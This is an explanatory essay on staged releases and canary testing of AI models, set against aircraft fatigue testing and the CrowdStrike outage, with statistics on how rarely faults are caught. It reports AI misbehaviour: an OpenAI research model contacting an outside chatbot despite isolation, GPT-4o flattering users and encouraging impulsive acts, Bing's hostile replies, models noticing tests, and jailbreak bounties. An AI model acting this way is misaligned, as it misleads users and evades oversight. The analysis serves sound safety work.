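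To remedy this, Wilkinson had recommended in 1979 that airlines report any defect in important fail-safe structure to both the manufacturer and the regulator, giving them a picture of the whole fleet. Fasteners in the tails of many 707s had been bending and working loose. In principle this could have revealed the fatigue problem in time, but mechanics often saw loose fasteners and had no reason to think these mattered.

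Better reporting has limits too. Boeing sends the FAA about 4,000 safety reports a year, and only 50 to 100 of them lead to compulsory orders, so an important report can easily look routine. Even a complete set of reports cannot correct a wrong belief about what happens when a part fails. In 2007 Boeing already knew that a lug had cracked, but it relied on its analysis that the other lug would hold.

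A manufacturer can test such a belief by breaking the part deliberately. Boeing did this with the original 707 tail before certification, using a pin at the top of the spar that failed at the test load. It tested the redesigned tail this way only after the accident, when its engineers cut through the top of the spar on a retired tail and applied increasing loads. The tail broke in much the same way as the one at Lusaka, at a load about 35 percent above that of a steady approach to land. A pilot could have exceeded that load by pulling the nose up.

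## How does staged release work for an AI model, and what differs from hardware?

An AI company usually gives a new model to its own staff first, then to outside testers, then to selected customers or a small share of traffic, and finally to everyone. Each group tries the model on more kinds of work than the one before, and the company can stop the release between stages. Unlike a lead aircraft, the model doesn't age, so the early groups can find faults only by using it in varied ways.

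### From staff to the public

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, covers research, use by employees and release to outside users. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before employees use the model and again before release, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI has held back models that needed more time to meet its safety standards, including GPT-6.1 Astra.

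During research, OpenAI keeps the model in an isolated environment with no live internet access. Staff use is much riskier because the model can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI first tests the model's behavior, partly by replaying records of work done with its coding assistant, Codex (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). Automatic monitors then check everything the model does for employees, and the company uses the results to help decide whether to release it.

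A few lead fuel assemblies can do only limited damage to a reactor. An AI model used only by staff can still cause a large accident, because it has access to the systems the company uses to build and run its products. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during AI development.

Outside testers deliberately look for faults. Before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with more than 100 testers from 29 countries who together spoke 45 languages, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. They had access to successive versions of the unfinished model for several months. A determined tester may quickly find a fault that ordinary users would rarely encounter, but the version tested may differ from the one the public will get.

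GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces, although the risks also depend on how companies use the models internally. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

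In a limited preview, selected customers use the model for real work. Some capabilities stay restricted for longer. For example, OpenAI gives only vetted users access to its Daybreak program for defending against cyberattacks and its Rosalind model for the life sciences. After general release, the company searches for misuse across accounts, which can reveal patterns that aren't visible in any single conversation.

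### How a canary release works

Google's *Canarying Releases* calls the share of live traffic that gets the new version the canary, and the rest the control group. Engineers can assign accounts to these groups by converting each account's name into an apparently random number from 0 to 99 and giving the new version to accounts with numbers from 0 to 4. About 5 percent of accounts get it, and each account keeps the same version throughout. Assigning every request separately would be a mistake for a chatbot, because a person's second question often depends on the first answer. If the new version answered the first question badly and the old version answered the second, the old version's results would suffer too.

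The two groups must also use the service at the same time. If engineers replaced the old version on a Monday and compared the results with Sunday's, they could mistake a difference in how people use the service on those days for a fault. The comparison should include busy hours, because some faults appear only under heavy load.

Next, the engineers choose what to measure. Suppose the new version fails on 20 percent of requests. With 5 percent of traffic on it, the service's overall failure rate rises by only 1 percentage point, which could look like ordinary variation. Counting each version's failures separately makes the problem obvious. The counting period also has to fit the canary, since a tally of errors over the past hour would include errors from before a 30-minute canary began. Google recommends using perhaps a dozen metrics at most, chosen for how well they reflect problems users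 notice, such as failed requests and slow responses.

These metrics suit a web server better than a chatbot, which can give a dangerous answer promptly and without an error message. The company can count complaints, low ratings and alerts from its monitors, but small changes in these take longer to detect. Suppose users give low ratings to 2 percent of conversations with the old version and 2.5 percent with the new one. Engineers need about 14,000 conversations in each group, all with different people, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference with a 5 percent false-alarm rate. Even then, people may rate a wrong answer highly because it sounds convincing.

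Finally, the engineers need a rule for stopping the release. They can program the system to return everyone to the old version if the canary's failure rate is too far above the control group's, and to expand the canary if the rates are similar. Google suggests starting with a small group and the clearest signs of trouble, such as crashes, then using less clear-cut metrics once the group is larger. Rollback is quick during the canary stage because most servers still run the old version and only have to take back the canary's traffic. Once everyone has the new version, rollback stays quick only if the company keeps enough capacity ready to run the old one.

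### The CrowdStrike update

On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, its software for detecting attacks on customers' computers. The update crashed Windows computers that received it. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, according to the company's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). By then it had affected about 8.5 million machines, an average of more than 100,000 a minute. The 8.5 million figure is an estimate from Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), which puts it at less than 1 percent of all Windows machines.

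The underlying fault had been on customers' computers for months. A new feature in the February 2024 version of Falcon was supposed to compare 21 pieces of information with patterns that CrowdStrike sent out, but the code supplied only 20. Between March and April, the company sent four sets of patterns that worked normally. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that these patterns accepted any value for the 21st item, so the software never tried to read it. One of the July patterns required a particular value, so the software tried to read the missing item and Windows crashed.

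CrowdStrike had released the February software in stages, first to its own staff, then early adopters, then everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the company did not stage the patterns. It treated them as configuration data and needed to send them quickly to counter new attacks. The staged release could not reveal the fault because nobody in the early groups had a pattern that triggered it. CrowdStrike cited the earlier successful updates among its reasons for trusting the July one, although none of those updates had tested the 21st item.

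If CrowdStrike had sent the July patterns to 1 percent of those machines first, about 85,000 would have crashed. That would still have been a serious failure, but CrowdStrike could have avoided most of the damage because the crashes began soon after the update arrived. Engineers would have had to monitor the first group separately, because the number of computers connected to CrowdStrike normally varies by about 1 percent from week to week, and a loss of 1 percent might have gone unnoticed in the total.

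Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair the others. GeekWire reported that the fix was to start a crashed machine in a restricted mode and delete the file. It took until July 29 for about 99 percent of the usual number of Windows machines to be back online.

CrowdStrike now sends new patterns to successively larger groups and collects data after each expansion before continuing. Its *One Year Later* (2025) describes further changes that let customers update test machines before critical ones or stay on a particular set of patterns. The software can also detect repeated crashes and switch itself to a safe mode. Customers who delay an update have to weigh the risk of a faulty update against the risk of going longer without protection from new attacks.

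An AI company that tests a model in stages can still expose every user to a defect if it changes the model's instructions, tools or safety filters for everyone at once. In Google's experience, new software and configuration changes trigger most incidents. A change to a model's standing instructions can affect every conversation, so it needs a canary release as much as a new model does.

### Identical copies, different users

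The 299 lead units needed to find a defect in 1 percent of a fleet have no direct equivalent for an AI model. Every copy has the same weights, the numbers that determine the model's behavior, so a flaw in one copy is in all of them, unless it comes from the computer running that copy. Running 299 copies on the same question would therefore reveal little except how much the answers vary when the model chooses its words partly at random.

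For an AI model, the fault rate has to be measured per use instead of per unit. If 1 percent of conversations trigger a fault, 299 independent conversations give a 95 percent chance of seeing it, whether they run on one copy or many. This calculation assumes that early conversations resemble later ones. A test group that writes mostly in English could have millions of conversations without revealing a fault that appears only in Thai.

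Some people also try to make a model cause harm. Unlike metal fatigue, attackers search for weak points, and one who finds a prompt that defeats a safeguard can repeat it thousands of times and share it. A low failure rate among early users who mean no harm is therefore poor evidence of how well the safeguards will withstand attack. A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, the UK AI Security Institute (October 2026) found that newer models more often said they were being tested.

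A company that restarts its evaluation with each model version would miss harms that take longer to appear than a version stays in service. Suppose people lose some skill after relying on a chatbot for a year, but the company replaces its model every four months. The harm will appear only in people who have used three versions in succession. The closest equivalent to a fleet leader is a person who has used successive models heavily for years, so to find slow harms, the company needs to follow the same people from one version to the next.

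### How quickly can a company take a model back?

A company that hosts a model on its own computers can return all users to the previous version in minutes if it has prepared to do so, whereas an airline may need years to replace a cracked fitting across its fleet. This speed helps only once the company has noticed the fault and decided to act.

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job, according to 日本時事新聞. The company now has a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This shortens only the time between the order and the stop, and stopping a model doesn't undo what it has done. If an AI agent has deleted files or sent emails, somebody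 has to restore the files and warn the recipients, much as technicians had to repair computers after CrowdStrike withdrew its update.

A developer can't roll back a model once people have downloaded its weights. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone use it. Publishing weights therefore requires stronger evidence than offering the same model as a hosted service.

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026. It had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent, still far above its predecessor's 33 percent. Moonshot published the weights on November 4, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian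 Raschka, December 2026). It therefore had 12 days to learn from the first users before the release became irreversible.

Twelve days is long enough to find common faults that users notice quickly. Suppose people had 100,000 independent conversations a day with the model. If none of the 1.2 million conversations contained a given kind of failure, its rate would be below about 1 in 400,000 by the rule of three. But if each failure took a week to be discovered, the company would know by November 4 only about failures from the first five days, and the bound would rise to about 1 in 170,000.

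The interval leaves little time for a repair. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 while it investigated and fixed the configuration error. That pause lasted about as long as Moonshot's whole interval. A fault that required retraining the model could take longer to fix.

More time on a hosted service would not have shown what people can do by modifying the weights, which is one of the main questions about them. Someone could train the model on the cyberattack material that Moonshot left out. Moonshot can test for this only by retraining copies of the model, or asking outside experts to do so, before publishing the weights. That could fit into 12 days if the experts were ready to start.

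*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that developers test each new model for a fixed period before using it internally for anything else. The period would start at 10 days and might increase to 90, because more capable models have problems that take longer to find, such as those involving memory, long tasks or large groups of agents. Twelve days seems short for a model that nobody can recall if 10 days is a reasonable minimum for one that its developer can still withdraw.

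### Utah's prescribing pilots

In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health can prescribe acne treatments that patients apply to the skin (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). The system chooses from a short list. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. Physicians review the decisions afterward for patients 101 through 500, then check a weekly sample.

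Utah had already allowed an AI system from Doctronic to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs. In that pilot, physicians review the first 250 patients' cases in real time and the next 1,000 afterward, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. If reviewers find no serious errors, the rule of three gives the following upper bounds on the rate of serious errors.

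| Pilot | Patients reviewed so far | 95 percent upper bound on the rate of serious errors |
|---|---|---|
| Nolla Health | 100 | 3% |
| Nolla Health | 500 | 0.6% |
| Doctronic | 250 | 1.2% |
| Doctronic | 1,250 | 0.24% |

A clean record for Nolla's first 100 patients would be modest evidence of safety. If the true rate of serious errors were 1 percent, there would still be a 37 percent chance of seeing none in 100 patients. At the 3 percent bound, physicians would find about 12 serious errors among the next 400 patients, but only after the system had issued the prescriptions. This may be acceptable for skin treatments, since most mistakes should be easier to correct than mistakes with heart medicine. A clean record through the 500th patient would be much stronger evidence, because at a 1 percent error rate there would be less than a 1 percent chance of seeing no serious errors.

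The weekly sample is a much slower way to find errors. Suppose the system treats 1,000 patients a week, physicians check 50 of them, and the true error rate is 0.6 percent. The physicians would need ten weeks for a 95 percent chance of finding even one error, and by then about 60 patients would have received a bad prescription. Nolla could find errors sooner by also asking patients about side effects and checking every complaint.

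These bounds assume that the physicians notice every serious error. A physician who has approved 80 sensible prescriptions in a row may look less closely at the next one, as Aloha's inspectors may have done with rivets. If physicians notice only half the errors, the bounds double to 6 percent and 1.2 percent. Some harm, such as an allergic reaction, may also appear only after treatment begins.

How much can be learned from the first patients also depends on the number of drugs. Doctronic's first 250 patients average little more than one for each of its 192 drugs, so a clean record would provide almost no evidence about most of the drugs individually. Nolla's 100 patients are more informative about each drug because its list is short.

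Discussing Doctronic's pilot, Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, warned that a vendor may be able to change its tool significantly after adoption without facing the same scrutiny again, TechTarget reported. If Nolla changed its model after the 500th patient, the 0.6 percent bound would apply only to the old model. Utah could again require physicians to approve every prescription for the first 100 patients after any substantial change.

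## Which defects have staged AI releases caught, and which have they missed?

Staged release has caught obvious faults that early users encountered within days, such as the hostile replies of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in February 2023. It has missed faults that early users liked, faults too small to show up in an average, and faults that a company's staff never encountered because they were using a different version. In several published cases, customers noticed the problem before the company's own tests detected it.

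### GPT-2, one size at a time

In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, a model that continues whatever text a person gives it, in four sizes. The company was worried about deliberate misuse, so each stage was a larger model rather than a larger group of users. It published a version with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. (Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and a model with more of them usually writes more convincingly.)

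Anyone could download each version, so OpenAI could not take one back. But the pauses between releases gave it time to study the smaller models before deciding whether to release the next one. In August OpenAI said a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could still change its plan to publish the largest.

Most of what OpenAI learned came from research it had arranged. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10, and the three largest versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, in order of increasing size. The small gain between the last two made OpenAI more willing to publish the largest model. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's own detector recognized about 95 percent of the largest model's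 text, which the company thought was too low to rely on the detector alone.

OpenAI also found "no strong evidence of misuse" in the nine months. This is weak evidence that nobody misused GPT-2, because successful propagandists have no reason to report what they did, and the company acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. The smaller models were also imperfect lead units for the largest, much as the original Boeing 707 tail was for the longer one, because misuse that requires long, coherent text might begin only with the largest model. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so it had less control over when other people would have such a model.

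### Hostile replies in the Bing preview

Microsoft tested its chatbot in more conventional stages. The company began testing a chat feature, code-named Sydney, in India in late 2020, using earlier models. From late summer 2022 it worked with OpenAI on GPT-4, the model that would power the new Bing. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) describes how specialists tried to provoke harmful replies, first from the model alone and then from the whole search product. In February 2023 Microsoft opened a limited preview to people from a waiting list.

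The preview of Microsoft's Bing chatbot exposed a fault within days. *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft's post about the first week, reports that in conversations of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into a tone the company had not intended. In the best-known example, the chatbot told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, that it loved him and that he was not happily married.

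Microsoft then limited each conversation to five turns (one question and one reply each) and each user to 50 turns a day. Five turns is a third of the length at which the company had seen trouble, which left a margin, like the rule that keeps new airliners below half the cycles of the test article. The limit barely affected most users, since the vast majority found their answers within five turns, and it gave the company time to work on the behavior. Soon afterward Microsoft raised the conversation limit to six turns and added a counter showing users how close they were to it.

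An average rating could easily have hidden this fault. In that first week, 71 percent of the ratings of Bing's answers were favorable. About 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages, so even if all of those had gone badly, average approval per conversation would have fallen by at most about one percentage point.

Somebody seems to have discovered such things before Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose they would be "impossible to discover in the lab", so his claim is doubtful. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) describes a complaint that Deepa Gupta, a user in India, posted on Microsoft's support forum in November 2022, saying that Sydney had become rude and had called her "irrelevant and doomed". *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* (Matsakis, 2023) reports that another user wanted Microsoft to remove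 the chatbot or fix it completely. The customer service representative who answered on the forum did not seem to understand the complaint. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Bing, first said there had been no negative feedback of this kind, then acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

Mollman could not confirm that Gupta's quotations were authentic, and the Indian trial used earlier models, so the fault may not have been exactly the same. But the complaint gave Microsoft a reason to test long, argumentative conversations before February. The preview did expose the problem while access was limited, but an earlier stage had probably produced the warning, and nobody passed it to the people who could act on it.

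### Flattery in GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, but it also endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the update had passed:

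- automated tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality;
- conversations with experienced staff, who judged how the model felt to use;
- safety tests, mostly concerned with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide; and
- an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new version and OpenAI compared their ratings and usage with other users'.

The automated results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some staff testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but new versions did not have to pass a test for sycophancy. The company weighed the testers' unease against the favorable results and released the update.

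OpenAI then watched users' reactions for two days. By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that something was wrong. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the flattery, and on Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. Users had the faulty version for up to five days. During that time people had asked it for personal advice, and the rollback could not undo the advice it had given.

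OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. One of the changes trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a shorter account OpenAI published first, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

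### Why approval ratings pointed the wrong way

An example shows why the A/B test could not expose the fault. Suppose the user has a sound idea in 90 out of 100 conversations and is mistaken in the other 10. The old version gets a thumbs-up in 80 percent of the conversations where the idea is sound. It tells the mistaken users that they are wrong, and only 40 percent of them approve, so its overall approval is 76 percent.

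The new version agrees with everyone and gets 80 percent approval in both groups, and therefore overall. The entire improvement comes from the 10 conversations in which it gives bad advice. Engineers would need about 1,700 conversations with each version to have a good chance of detecting the rise. Further conversations would only make them more confident in the wrong conclusion that the new version was better, whereas in the earlier example of low ratings for a chatbot, a larger group made a fault easier to see.

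Timing makes this worse because a user can rate an answer a few seconds after reading it, but the result of quitting a job or confronting a relative may take months to appear.

OpenAI had also used signals of user approval both to train the model and to test it. If approval is a flawed measure of quality, training on it pushes the model toward the flaw, and a test based on it then gives the flawed model a high score. De Havilland made a similar mistake with the Comet when it ran its fatigue test on a cabin section that earlier overloading had strengthened. A better test would give the model messages that confidently assert something false and count how often it agrees. This test doesn't require real users, so a company can run it before the first stage of a release.

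OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its review and treat behavior problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence was testers' judgment and the A/B results were good. It also planned an optional early phase for users who wanted to give direct feedback. It had released this update without an announcement because it expected the change to be subtle, and it promised to announce even small updates in the future.

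Giving more weight to testers' impressions will also cause false alarms. How many depends on how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out well, which OpenAI's account doesn't include. But a false alarm would usually just delay an update, which seems minor compared with releasing a model that gives bad advice to millions of people.

### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

Copies of an AI model behave identically only if the computers running them work correctly. In August 2025, some of the computers running Anthropic's Claude models malfunctioned. Anthropic runs these models on three kinds of chip, from Amazon, Nvidia and Google. Its *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems around the models.

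| Fault | Introduced | Effect | First fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | August 5 | Worse answers from the model Sonnet 4 | September 4 |
| A wrong setting on servers with Google chips | August 25 | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and errors in code | September 2 |
| New code triggered an error in software that prepares programs for Google chips | August 25 | The model sometimes failed to consider the likeliest next word | September 4 |

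The first fault initially sent about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers misdirected many more, and the share peaked at 16 percent during one hour on August 31. About 30 percent of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

Anthropic ran standard tests of ability and safety on its systems and sent changes to small canary groups first. The tests missed the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

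Mixing results from the right and wrong servers probably made the problem harder to detect. Suppose the model answers 90 percent of test questions correctly on the right servers and 70 percent on the wrong ones. If 0.8 percent of questions go to the wrong servers, the overall score falls from 90 percent to 89.84 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that drop with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, engineers would need more than 550,000 questions before the change and as many after it. When the share rises to 16 percent, the score falls to 86.8 percent, and they would need about 1,600 questions each time. Comparing the two groups of servers directly would take only about 60 questions per group.

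This is why a canary's failures are counted separately. But the faulty group at Anthropic was not a canary, and nobody knew in advance which servers to compare. After the incident, the company decided to run its quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

The mixture of symptoms slowed the diagnosis. One customer might see Thai characters in an English answer while another got subtly worse code and a third noticed nothing. Anthropic's system also tended to send a person's follow-up messages to the same server, so some people had a long run of bad answers. With the third fault, the same request could succeed once and fail the next time. Each fault explained only some of the complaints, so engineers looking for a single cause would have had trouble accepting any of the right explanations.

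Even when complaints jumped on August 29, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. Its privacy rules, which protect customers, also made the faults harder to reproduce because they limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

An earlier workaround had hidden the third fault. In December 2024 engineers found that the model occasionally dropped the most likely next word, and they added code to work around the problem. In August 2025 they removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause. Removing it exposed a deeper error. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, a programmer who criticized the apparent lack of unit tests, which automatically check small pieces of code, and thought Anthropic was relying too much on broad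 tests of the model. A unit test for this error would have taken fewer resources than a canary release, but it might also have missed the error, which appeared only with certain models and when the chips processed certain numbers of requests together.

User complaints did more than any release stage to reveal the three faults. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that helped it isolate the faults.

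### Incidents in 2026

Anthropic had a similar experience with Claude Code the next spring. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company attributes a month of complaints to three changes, none of which altered the models themselves.

On March 4 Anthropic reduced how long Claude Code reasoned by default, because long pauses made it seem frozen. In the company's tests, the change had made results slightly worse and delays much shorter, which Anthropic considered a good trade. Users disagreed, and Anthropic restored the old setting after 34 days. The tests had measured the effect correctly, but they couldn't measure which setting users would prefer.

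The second change, on March 26, was supposed to discard Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a programming error, Claude Code discarded it again at every later turn, so Claude kept working without the reasoning behind its earlier choices. The error got through human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's staff. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments, one of them internal, made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic fixed it after 15 days.

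The third change was an instruction to keep final replies under about 100 words and the text between steps even shorter. Anthropic tested it internally for several weeks without seeing a decline, then released it on April 16 alongside a new model, Opus 4.7. Complaints prompted a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3 percent drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after releasing it.

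As in 2025, the faults overlapped and affected different users at different times, so they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic's staff had been poor lead users partly because many of them used a different version of Claude Code from the public one. The company said more of them would now use the exact public version. It also promised to test every change to the standing instructions broadly, and to gradually release any change that might make Claude less capable.

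Automated review may catch some of these errors earlier. Anthropic gave two of its models the code containing the March 26 error, along with the related code they needed to understand it. Opus 4.7 found the error, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. The test covered only one error, which the engineers already knew about, so it doesn't show how many others Opus 4.7 would miss or how many false alarms it would raise.

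In September 2026, OpenAI's monitors caught a different kind of fault before release, when its research model contacted an outside chatbot. This was easier to detect than flattery or a slight decline in quality. A model that is supposed to be cut off from the internet should have no outside traffic, so a single message is enough to show a fault, without any statistical comparison.

### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

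Waymo, the driverless taxi company, staged its service by place and by type of road. By November 2026 it was offering freeway rides in only five of its 13 operating areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California*).

Several Waymo cars drove into active construction zones on freeways, and one tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides after California DMV says the robotaxis*). On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". The order applied only to California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere, which made sense if its cars in other states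 were running the same software.

Waymo says its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026) reports the company's finding that they were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo also said that the freeway incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. The low overall crash rate is compatible with the regulator's concern, because most miles on any road have no construction crew.

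Suppose a car meets a confusing lane closure once every 50,000 freeway miles and mishandles one in 20 of them, which works out to one failure per million miles. A 100,000-mile trial would have only about a 10 percent chance of including a failure. If the service then grows to a million freeway miles a week, it will average one failure a week. An operator can find such a fault sooner by building awkward closures on a test track, but only if its engineers think of the right ones.

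Staging didn't prevent the incidents, but it limited the disruption because Waymo could withdraw from freeways and keep carrying passengers on city streets. Waymo also returned to an earlier stage, since testing with trained specialists was to continue, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). But this was the second halt to freeway rides in California that year, as Potter points out in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. That suggests Waymo had resumed after the first halt without preparing the cars for every kind of closure they would meet.

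### Sorting the cases

| Type of defect | Case | People exposed | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential for misuse | GPT-2, 2019 | Anyone, once OpenAI published each version | Research by partners |
| Bad behavior in unusual use | Bing, 2023 | Preview users | Users and a journalist, during the preview |
| Bad behavior that users like | GPT-4o, 2025 | ChatGPT's users | Feedback after full release |
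| Faulty servers | Claude, 2025 | Up to 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests in an hour | Users' complaints |
| Settings and program code | Claude Code, 2026 | Customers, in overlapping groups | Users' complaints, then wider tests |
| Failure of isolation | OpenAI research model, 2026 | No customers | Automatic monitors |
| Rare outside conditions | Waymo, 2026 | Passengers and other road users in the freeway areas | Incidents on the road |

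Only the Waymo fault looks like it was missed mainly because of too little early use. A larger A/B test would have made OpenAI more confident in the flattering version of GPT-4o, and Anthropic would have learned little more by having more employees use a version of Claude Code that differed from the public one. The Bing preview was large enough, but Microsoft could have acted earlier on a single complaint. For most of these faults, measuring the right thing or reading complaints sooner would have helped more than enlarging the first group.

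These cases can't show how often staged release works, because companies publish the faults that customers notice far more often than the ones they fix before customers notice. Suppose early stages catch 180 of 200 faults, and companies publish 9 of those 180 and all 20 that got through. Staged release would have caught 90% of all the faults but only about 31% of the published ones.

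## Who should receive a new AI model first?

No single group can find every kind of defect in an AI model. A sensible order starts with people who know how to look for serious faults and have agreed to do so, then adds ordinary users, including enough from groups the first testers didn't represent. The people or organizations that receive a model before general release, called the *early-access population*, largely determine which faults the company finds in time and who is harmed by the rest.

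### Six possible first groups

| Group | Likely to find | Leaves out | Risk to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Errors in office work and programming | Most people outside the technology industry | Low for individuals, but a fault can damage the company's systems |
| Expert testers | Ways around safeguards, and bad advice in their own fields | Ordinary users, and fields with no tester | Low, though some have to read disturbing material |
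| Government institutes | Help with cyberattacks or weapons | Everyday harms, such as flattery | Low, if they isolate their tests |
| Paying volunteers | Faults in long or demanding work | People who can't pay or who avoid new products | Moderate, but they chose it |
| Random share of users | Common faults in typical use | Most members of small groups | Falls on people who may not know about it |
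| Stratified sample | Faults concentrated in groups the company has listed | Groups nobody thought to list | Higher for each member of a small group |

Hours of expert testing are hard to add up because testers differ so much in skill. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards against misuse. It had offered outsiders rewards for finding a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats safeguards across many kinds of request. More than 1,000 hours of testing produced none, yet the UK AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief initial test. The rule of three would treat those 1,000 hours as interchangeable trials, despite the differences in skill that the institute's result showed.

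A safety testing institute can test only what a company lets it test, unless the law requires otherwise. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, describes the first time Anthropic left the UK institute out of pre-release testing.

Paying customers use a model for harder work than most people do, but AI companies often ask them what it does well, which reveals little about its faults. For example, Anthropic published a report from the payments company Stripe that Fable 5 had converted a huge codebase in a day, work that would have taken a team more than two months. Some staged releases also have purposes other than finding faults. Anthropic included Fable 5 in its subscriptions for only two weeks at first because it was unsure that it had enough computing capacity.

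A *stratified sample* takes a chosen number of users from each of several groups. Suppose 0.5 percent of a chatbot's users write mainly in Thai, and a fault affects one in 100 of them. A random sample of 10,000 users would include about 50 Thai-language users, and there would be a 39 percent chance that the fault affects at least one of them. If the company includes 300 instead, the chance rises to 95 percent. Each Thai-language user is then six times as likely to be in the trial, so analysts must give each one a sixth of the normal weight when they estimate the fault's overall frequency. The method works only if somebody suspects beforehand that language matters.

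### Finding a rare harm

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics program at Santa Clara University, notes that OpenAI's chief executive had claimed 800 million weekly users. At that number, 0.07 percent is about 560,000 people a week.

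Suppose a new version harms one in ten of these people and nobody else. A trial with 10,000 random users would include about seven people with possible signs, and there is about a 50 percent chance that it would harm none of them. The company would need about 43,000 users for a 95 percent chance of at least one case. Sampling messages is even less efficient, because only about one in 10,000 messages contained these signs.

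It is also much easier to include a harmed person in a trial than to recognize one. People with psychosis or mania can get worse for many reasons. If two in ten would deteriorate during the trial with the old version and three in ten with the new one, engineers would need about 290 of them on each version for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. To include that many, a random sample would need about 420,000 users on each version. OpenAI has enough users for this, but its records contain conversations, not medical outcomes, so engineers couldn't tell from them whether someone who stopped writing had recovered or was in the hospital.

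### Oversampling people at risk

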